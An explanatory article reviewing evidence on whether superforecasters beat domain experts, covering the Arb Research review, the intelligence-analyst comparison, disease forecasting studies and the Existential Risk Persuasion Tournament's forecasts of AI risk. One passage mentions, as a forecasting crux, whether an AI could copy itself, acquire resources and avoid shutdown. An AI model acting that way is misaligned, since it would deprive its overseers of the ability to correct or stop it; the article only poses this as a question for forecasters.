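# Superforecasters versus domain experts: the 2022 Arb Research review and what it means for AI forecasts

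## What did the Arb review ask, and what did it conclude?

A superforecaster is someone with an outstanding accuracy record in forecasting tournaments, where people put probabilities on future events and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Most superforecasters are generalists who forecast elections, wars, oil prices and epidemics without working in those fields. Much of the interest in them comes from reports that they predict better than domain experts, people with professional or academic knowledge of the subject.

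In March 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb Research, searched for the studies behind those reports. They found few, and most were weak. Their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leech posts as "technicalities".

### Where superforecasters came from

In the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. The blogger Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event on a ten-point scale. The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-third chance. They did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than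 formal statistical models. They did no better inside their own speciality than outside it. They did clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins notes people rarely mention.

The study gave participants little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, and there were no public winners or losers.

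The next test was a contest organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In June 2010 it invited bids for a programme named Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), was based on the premise that mathematically combining many independent judgments makes forecasts more accurate. Five research teams competed from 2011, answering questions the intelligence community chose on topics such as Brent crude prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

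Each year GJP named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. Colleagues whom the project consulted disagreed sharply about the idea, and some predicted that the superforecasters' luck would not last and they would soon fall back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues report that, as a group, they did not. Individual membership was less stable: in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, which is high for a 2% cut-off but leaves some room for luck.

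These forecasters are often called amateurs in the sense that geopolitics was not their job, but they were well educated. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants from GJP's first two years. GJP had recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required at least a bachelor's degree. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

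### Scoring a forecast

The tournament graded people by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if it happens and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

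GJP's own papers use an older version of the Brier score that also adds the squared gap for the "no" side. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so Mellers and colleagues give 0.125 for the successful 75% forecast. Percentage comparisons are the same on either scale. When a researcher reports that one group beat another by 20%, this normally means that its Brier score was 20% lower.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

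### Markets, pools and the gain from combining

A prediction market is one of two common ways to combine many people's views into one forecast. People trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract paying $1 trades at $0.30, the market's forecast is about 30%, and anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. The price moves only when somebody trades, so a market with few active traders can lag behind what its members know. Some markets address this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In GJP's version, buying 100 shares of a $100 contract in a new market raised the price from $50.00 to $59.87.

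In a prediction pool (many papers say "prediction poll"), people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one forecaster who says 40% and another who says 10%. If the event does not happen, their individual scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the simple average of their forecasts, 25%, scores 0.0625.

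Whenever forecasters disagree, their average forecast scores better than they typically do individually, regardless of the outcome or how little they know. This is because the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.085 − 0.0225. A study that compares a pooled crowd of forecasters with individual experts will therefore credit the forecasters with an advantage that any crowd would have had.

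Atanasov and colleagues say crowds do well because people hold different information and because their random errors partly cancel, though less so when they all err in the same direction. A good formula for combining forecasts can improve accuracy further. GJP's formula kept only recent forecasts and gave extra weight to people with good records; in the fourth season, the most accurate member of the ordinary teams got about 16 times the weight of the median member. It then "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50%, on the reasoning that if many people each reach 70% from different evidence, all the evidence together should justify more than 70%. With the setting used for ordinary teams that season, a raw 70% became about 78%.

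Tetlock and colleagues attributed a 35% improvement over plain averaging to GJP's statistical methods, and roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. Later data suggest that the forecasters themselves mattered more than those figures imply. On 136 questions from the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues found that crowds of superforecasters were 21% more accurate than ordinary crowds more than three times their size. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the full statistical formula applied to the ordinary teams' forecasts by 15%. This is good evidence that superforecasters are better than other forecasters, but it can't show that they are better than domain experts, because no group of experts took part in the comparison.

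### The review

Leech and Yagudin started from that gap. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded their review, which took 2.1 person-weeks. They were given an initial set of studies, including those of GJP and a project by the forecasting company Hypermind with Johns Hopkins University, and used the references and authors to find more. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "superforecasters" and "wisdom of crowds" combined with "experts". They also checked other IARPA programmes and searched a database of niche prediction markets, where they found studies of markets on Hollywood films and Supreme Court rulings. The search was quick, though both knew the field, and they said their conclusions were mostly "pretty uncertain".

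Yagudin co-leads Samotsvety, a group of competitive forecasters. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists him as seventh and then third in the first two seasons of the tournament CSET-Foretell, and puts his Brier score on the public platform Good Judgment Open about a third below the median. With that record, he had little to gain from lowering the reputation of top forecasters, which makes the sceptical parts of the review somewhat more persuasive.

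The most useful thing Leech and Yagudin did was to split one loose slogan into several claims.

| Claim | Verdict in 2022 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters beat the public | True | 99% |
| Forecasters beat simple models | True | 95% |
| Forecasters beat experts with classified information | GJP's best method beat the analysts' market, partly through better aggregation | 85% |
| Averaged forecasters beat experts | Not in the study they found, where the average did notably worse | None given |
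| Aggregated forecasters beat experts | A small edge, about 3%, in one unpublished study | None given |

They called the first claim almost trivial. People who enter forecasting contests follow the news more closely than most and care more about reasoning well, so they should win through effort alone, even if practice and training didn't help.

The second claim reverses the 2005 result, in which the models won. It is also becoming outdated faster than the other claims, because the best automated forecasters are no longer "simple models". *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis that draws heavily on analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that AI systems now forecast better than the public and come close to the platform's combined community forecast, but still trail professional forecasters.

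The evidence on experts was thin. The claim about classified information comes from the widely repeated figure that amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin objected that the amateurs' forecasts came from a weighted pool and the analysts' from a market. When both groups used markets, they performed about equally well. The review originally credited the pool's win to "superforecasters", but Leech and Yagudin changed this to GJP's best-performing aggregation method after a commenter pointed out that the pool consisted mostly of ordinary GJP forecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, agreed in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts.

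Part of the objection assumes that pools generally beat markets, at least while markets stay small and thinly traded. The evidence is mixed. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which reports an earlier GJP experiment with more than 2,400 participants, found that market prices beat a plain average of pooled forecasts, and that team pools beat the market only after weighting and recalibration. Its markets had no automated market maker. When Atanasov and colleagues compared pools with markets that had one, the pools' lead was too small to distinguish from chance. So using a market may have put the analysts at less of a disadvantage than the review implies, though much depends on how thinly they traded.

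The last two claims differ in whether they concern a plain average of forecasters or a like-for-like comparison between two crowds. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that made the like-for-like comparison, on infectious diseases. In the study they considered the best overall, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

Arb also gave a 33% probability that the bar for becoming a top forecaster is low, meaning that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best. They listed this among their conclusions, though they thought it more likely false than true. In a footnote, they explained that the answer depends on what counts as low and how good Hypermind's trained forecasters are, and that official "top forecasters" vary a good deal. In CSET-Foretell, for example, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times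 better than the team with that label. They also gave a 40% probability that machine learning is a field where expertise helps.

### Why Tetlock's book did not count

Leech and Yagudin left Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* out of the main comparison, although people often cite it as evidence against experts. Yagudin explained that nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock ran the study, so it could not have tested them.

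In April 2022 Leech reported a further problem in a comment under the review. Leech had remembered Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists match experts, but found on checking that the "dilettantes" in the main experiment were experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area. Tetlock defines the term only in the last appendix. The result still counts against specialists, since a doctorate in the right region apparently added little accuracy over a doctorate in the wrong one. But it compares two kinds of expert, and the undergraduates, who were the only real novices in the study, did far worse than either.

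### The 2023 restatement

A year later, Leech and Yagudin wrote *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) for a policy audience. They now tentatively concluded that, in the fields researchers have studied, such as politics, top forecasters do slightly better on average than both experts and markets. They thought that ensembles, which combine experts, forecasters, models and markets, were probably best of all. They also put the best forecasters' advantage over experts without training in probabilistic forecasting at "10% or more".

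This is firmer than the 2022 text, which gave no overall verdict on whether forecasters beat experts, though the evidence had hardly changed. The article relies on the same 3% figure from infectious diseases and the same comparison with intelligence analysts, in which the like-for-like difference was 10% and not statistically significant. Neither figure supports "10% or more" with any confidence. The opening also cites Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than "dilettantes" as a case of non-experts matching experts, a reading Leech had corrected eleven months earlier.

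The article makes a better argument for consulting forecasters, which holds even if they are no more accurate than the best experts. Outsiders can identify good forecasters from their public track records, but most experts have only publications and job titles, which are weak evidence of how well they predict. A policymaker may therefore have to choose between the best forecaster and an average expert, and could reasonably pick the forecaster even if the best expert, whom nobody can identify, would have done better. Leech and Yagudin conceded in a footnote that there was not enough data to tell whether top forecasters beat top experts.

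## Have top forecasters beaten intelligence analysts and health experts?

The claim that amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30% began with a leak to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. On 1 November 2013 he wrote that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts did on average, even though the analysts could see intercepted communications and other classified material. His source was an unnamed participant in the project, and he cited no study.

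People now usually trace the figure to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. Ignatius can't have relied on the paper's full results, because its data come from GJP's third season, which ran from August 2013 to May 2014, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous season's results. Leech and Yagudin looked for another comparison with the analysts and found none, so the claim rests on Goldstein's paper.

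### What Goldstein compared

The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which ran on the agencies' classified network from 2010 until its funding expired in 2020. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, trading for points instead of money. Goldstein took 139 questions that had run both there and in GJP's tournament. The ICPM's average daily Brier score was 0.23, and GJP's best method scored 0.15, or 34.7% lower. Good Judgment does not know which 139 of the season's 161 questions these were, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

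GJP's researchers called their prediction pools "surveys", and the winning method was "All Surveys Logit". It had four steps:

1. Take the most recent forecasts from a selection of the people in the pools.
2. Weight each person by past accuracy, expertise and psychometric profile.
3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), take the weighted average, and convert the result back to a probability.
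4. Push the combined forecast p towards 0 or 1 by replacing it with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1.

Suppose one person says 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) and another, who has twice the weight, says 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Step 3 gives combined odds of about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. Atanasov and colleagues report that GJP set a to 1.5 for its ordinary teams a season later. With that value, the final forecast is 83%, more confident than either person's own forecast.

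Expertise is one of the traits in step 2, so the method behind the amateurs' win took expertise into account. Goldstein's team chose this method as the best of about twenty after seeing the results, which tends to make the winning method look better than it is. This effect is probably small here, because they reported that several other GJP methods were within 2% of the best one.

### Where the gap came from

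GJP also ran a prediction market that season. It scored about 10% better than the ICPM, but the difference was not statistically significant. That puts GJP's market at about 0.21 against the ICPM's 0.23, so only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap remains when both groups trade in markets. The other 0.06 is the difference between GJP's market and its best pool. A plain average of the GJP forecasters did notably worse than the ICPM. GJP's forecasters therefore did worse than the analysts or much better, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

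Nobody pooled the analysts' probabilities and ran them through GJP's formula, so nobody knows how the analysts would have done with it. Yagudin argued in the comments under the Arb review that the formula would have helped them a lot. Yagudin reasoned that GJP's market and pool drew on more or less the same people, so the difference between the two must come mainly from the method.

That argument is flawed because GJP's best pool had better forecasters than GJP's market, as well as a better formula. According to Atanasov and colleagues, all 126 active superforecasters worked in the pools in the third season, and nobody took part in both a pool and a market. Some of the 0.06 is therefore due to the superforecasters, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

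However, the pool also included forecasters who were not superforecasters, so Leech and Yagudin had to correct their review. When the commenter, Tim Oliver, raised the point, Yagudin first defended the original wording by quoting GJP's own researchers, who had described the result as a win for superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin changed the text on 8 March 2022, and on 14 March a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Atanasov and colleagues repeated the original claim in 2024, citing Goldstein.

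### Good Judgment's reply

Without a direct comparison, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler made an indirect one. In its fourth season, GJP ran a market for superforecasters only. The company's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% a year earlier, a superforecaster market would presumably have beaten the ICPM too.

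This inference assumes that margins carry over from one year's questions to the next and that "no significant difference" means "equal". But a second calculation gives a similar result. In the fourth season, the superforecasters' market scored 20% better than GJP's ordinary market. If the ordinary market was 10% better than the ICPM, the superforecasters' market was about 28% better than the ICPM (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). In a passage Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock similarly said that GJP beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, roughly the margin by which superforecasters were beating GJP's own market.

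30% is a reasonable guess at how far superforecasters would have beaten the analysts if both groups had used prediction markets. It is much weaker evidence that generalists beat experts, because GJP had picked its superforecasters from thousands of people by their scores, while nobody had picked out the top 2% of the analysts. Some analysts may have been just as good, but the ICPM's price mixed their views with everyone else's.

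### Were the analysts forecasting as experts?

Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, raised a different problem in the comments. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world. Participants chose which questions to answer, so they may have kept to their own subjects or traded on others as a break from work. Nobody can say whether an ICPM price reflects expert opinion without knowing who traded on which questions.

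Ruhl also thought the result might reflect secrecy more than skill, because people tend to give secret information more weight than public information. Differences in motivation may also explain the result. GJP gave active participants gift certificates worth $250 that season, while the analysts played for points. Many of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that analysts had little professional incentive to use forecasting platforms.

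The ICPM may still have been a strong benchmark, since there is some evidence that it was more accurate than the analysts' usual reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared it with 41 written intelligence reports and found the market significantly more accurate.

However, the reports used words instead of numbers, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. Each reader also made their own forecast. In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary disputing the result, Mandel (2019) points out that readers who were better forecasters also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The scores may therefore reflect the readers' skill more than the writers'.

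### What a fair comparison would need

In a footnote to their 2023 article, Leech and Yagudin complain that studies often fail to control for crowd size, for whether both groups answer the same questions, and for how often each group updates its forecasts. The dispute over the ICPM suggests that studies should also use the same formula to combine each group's forecasts and ask the experts questions in their own field.

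Generalists and experts should also be selected the same way. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe how organisers usually find top forecasters. They start with thousands of people, pose at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. An organiser who does this for generalists but recruits experts by job title is comparing the best generalists with average experts.

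A fair comparison also requires both groups to be trying to optimise the same score. Goldstein used a Brier score averaged over the days a question was open, which was also how GJP rewarded its pool members. Leech and Yagudin point out that this rule encourages exaggeration on questions such as "Will X happen by June?" If X happens early, the question closes early, and each day's forecast makes up a larger share of the average. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by stating a slightly higher probability than they believe. Traders on the ICPM had no such incentive, so the pool may have had a small advantage because it had practised under the scoring rule used in the comparison.

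### Forecasters and health professionals

Research on infectious disease comes closer to these conditions. In their summary, Leech and Yagudin write that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly in the "best study", but they don't name it. Their description best fits a project by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report that 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020, including questions about case counts and the spread of outbreaks to new places.

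An "expert" here was anyone who reported a professional background in health. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the participants, and another 15% worked in other health fields. The skilled forecasters were 132 people whom Hypermind had vetted over several years in its geopolitical and business market. Only 11 of them had any health background.

The published paper does not compare the two groups' accuracy directly. The nearest it comes is the make-up of the final top ten:

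| Background | Share of all participants | Places in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Any health profession | 69% | 7 |
| Hypermind skilled forecaster | 23% | 5 |
| Both | 2% | 2, including first place |

Health professionals took about as many of the ten places as their numbers would predict, and skilled forecasters took about twice as many as theirs would. People with both backgrounds did best relative to their numbers. Ten places are far too few to settle anything, but this is weak evidence that forecasting skill mattered more than a health background and that the two work well together.

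The unpublished follow-up had a similar result. Emile Servan-Schreiber of Hypermind and the Johns Hopkins team compared skill and expertise directly, and Leech and Yagudin took the results from a Hypermind talk. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts with forecasting experience were more accurate than either group. Leech and Yagudin describe this as a test on 217 forecasting problems, but in Sell and colleagues' paper, 217 is the total number of possible answers to the 61 questions. The probabilities of the answers to each question must add up to 100%, so those answers are not independent and the sample is effectively much smaller than 217. A 3% difference over 61 questions could easily be luck.

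Both groups answered the same questions on the same platform, a clear improvement on the ICPM comparison. However, about 390 participants had a health background, while 121 were skilled forecasters without one, so the experts had the larger crowd if the follow-up used everybody. The design may also have made the groups look more alike than they were, because after making a first forecast on a question, each participant saw an average of everyone's recent forecasts and could move towards it.

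Self-selection could bias the result in either direction. The organisers recruited experts largely through newsletters and professional networks, and those who signed up presumably liked forecasting more than most of their colleagues. Leech and Yagudin note that this could understate the forecasters' advantage over ordinary experts. But the experts, unlike Hypermind's forecasters, had not been screened for skill. The final round also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Sell and colleagues acknowledge that people with public-health duties may have less time to forecast during an outbreak.

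The method of combining forecasts made a far larger difference than the 3%. On the 54 questions posted after the Hypermind forecasters joined, the median participant scored 0.465, no better than assigning equal probability to every answer still possible. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. A formula much like GJP's scored 0.245, which was 26% better than the plain average and better than every individual.

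### Other tests during the pandemic

Leech and Yagudin also started from the work of the forecasting researcher Thomas McAndrew. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew and colleagues, 2022) describes a project from early 2020 that questioned experts in modelling infectious disease. The average of their forecasts accurately predicted confirmed cases a week ahead. The project had no group of generalists to compare them with, so it is less help on this question than it first appears.

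For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022), Codi, Luk and colleagues, including McAndrew, recruited 404 people from the public platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021, with no separate expert group. They compared the crowd's forecasts with those of an ensemble of up to 48 computer models. The crowd was more accurate on three of six forecasts of US cases and four of six forecasts of deaths, which is roughly a draw. Anyone on the two platforms could volunteer, so the participants were not superforecasters either, and some may have been health experts.

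Experts do clearly beat people with no forecasting record. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared 140 British experts with 2,086 members of the public, who all answered the same four questions in April 2020 about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts, who included epidemiologists and statisticians, were more accurate, though they still badly underestimated the pandemic. They were also better at giving ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Their lead held against the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, so skill with numbers doesn't fully explain it.

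A more recent study outside AI also leans towards the experts. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024) analysed weekly forecasts of cases and deaths collected from volunteers between May and August 2021. The crowd did about as well as the European Forecast Hub's official ensemble, and volunteers who called themselves experts tended to do somewhat better than the rest. But the organisers had not selected the other volunteers for past accuracy, so the study doesn't show how either group would compare with superforecasters.

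## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show about AI forecasts?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, platform and rewards, so it meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than the contest with the intelligence analysts did. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The team behind it became the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

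The institute's posts give different numbers of people in each group. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risk, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts on AI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Most of the others worked on nuclear war, biological risk, climate change or long-run risks in general.

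### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger describes four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
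3. The organisers merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams, whose members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

Every participant had to forecast the main existential risks and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Team members voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, encourages honest forecasts.

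Rewarding forecasters once the outcome is known doesn't work for a question about 2100, since few people will care about a bonus that arrives in 78 years. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. The organisers hoped that the best way to guess the conclusion of a careful, well-informed group would be to work out the right answer.

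Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with known outcomes. One third had no incentive, one third earned money for accuracy, and one third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. But the method depends on the group being predicted being roughly right. If superforecasters share a mistake about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake.

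Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger says that participants were rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts, and that the institute's report mainly uses participants' own forecasts, which carried no such reward. The estimates for 2100 below are therefore closer to ordinary survey answers than the word "tournament" suggests, though participants had spent months discussing them.

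### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and the AI medians come from Hadshar.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% (all fields) |
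| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% (all fields) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear experts) |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did. But the two groups gave nearly the same answer for asteroids and other natural causes, where a long historical record exists. This agreement suggests that the experts weren't simply bad at handling small probabilities.

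The experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only a 2% to 3% chance.

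A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Participants gave estimates on the assumption that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times higher, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist, such as whether people can control them and whether killing everyone is feasible.

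### Months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The exception was the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on this convergence, since news during those months may have caused it. Dropouts also make it harder to interpret. A commenter under the institute's announcement notes that 51% of the experts left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

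Ideally rational people who pool their evidence should move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong for decades. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

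Participants who commented under the institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. The work took longer than they expected, replies could take more than a week, and one participant never got to know their teammates, who were "mostly anonymous usernames".

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and video calls. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

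The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. However, the organisers had picked people from the two extremes, who may be unusually hard to persuade.

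The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

One should expect a small number here. Nobody can consistently expect to become more worried on average, because they would then already have reason to be more worried today. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The participant's estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, and the average weighted by those chances is 25%. A single result could still change someone's view a great deal. The sceptics gave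 the METR finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate about tenfold.

Over longer periods the two sides were much closer. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause some severe harm in the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

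### Which group was more accurate by 2025?

In September 2025 the institute published the tournament's first accuracy results, covering 38 of its 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost identically. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

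Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave the crowd a weak lead over the no-change rule but not over trend extrapolation. This result limits Leech and Yagudin's 2022 claim, made with 95% confidence, that forecasters beat simple models. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

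The two groups nearly tied overall but differed clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
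| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

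But the outcomes are far from independent. The same advances in language models raised all three benchmark scores, and better mathematical reasoning helped with both MATH and the Olympiad. Suppose all four outcomes happen if AI progress is fast, and none happen if it is slow. If the experts gave fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, the four results together would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, no more than any one of them would alone. The real ratio lies between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably much nearer 2.5. This is decent evidence that the experts had a better sense of the pace of AI in 2022, but little more than a single result would provide.

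On two climate questions, experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on AI, where this made them more accurate. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about their own technologies, though two climate questions can't establish that.

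### From benchmarks to extinction

The tournament provided no evidence that people who predict AI progress well also judge its risks well, so the experts' greater accuracy on AI benchmarks doesn't show that their 3% estimate for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

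This also rules out the opposite argument, that superforecasters' long record on short-run questions makes their low estimates more credible. That argument would have some support if the more accurate forecasters had tended to give lower estimates of risk, but they didn't.

The correlation is an imperfect test because it uses accuracy on all the resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, and participants' scores were probably too similar to reveal a modest relationship. In a comparison more specific to AI, Karger's team took the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried, and found that their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. Because the two groups made nearly the same predictions for the next few years, we can't tell from the results of those years which group is right about 2100.

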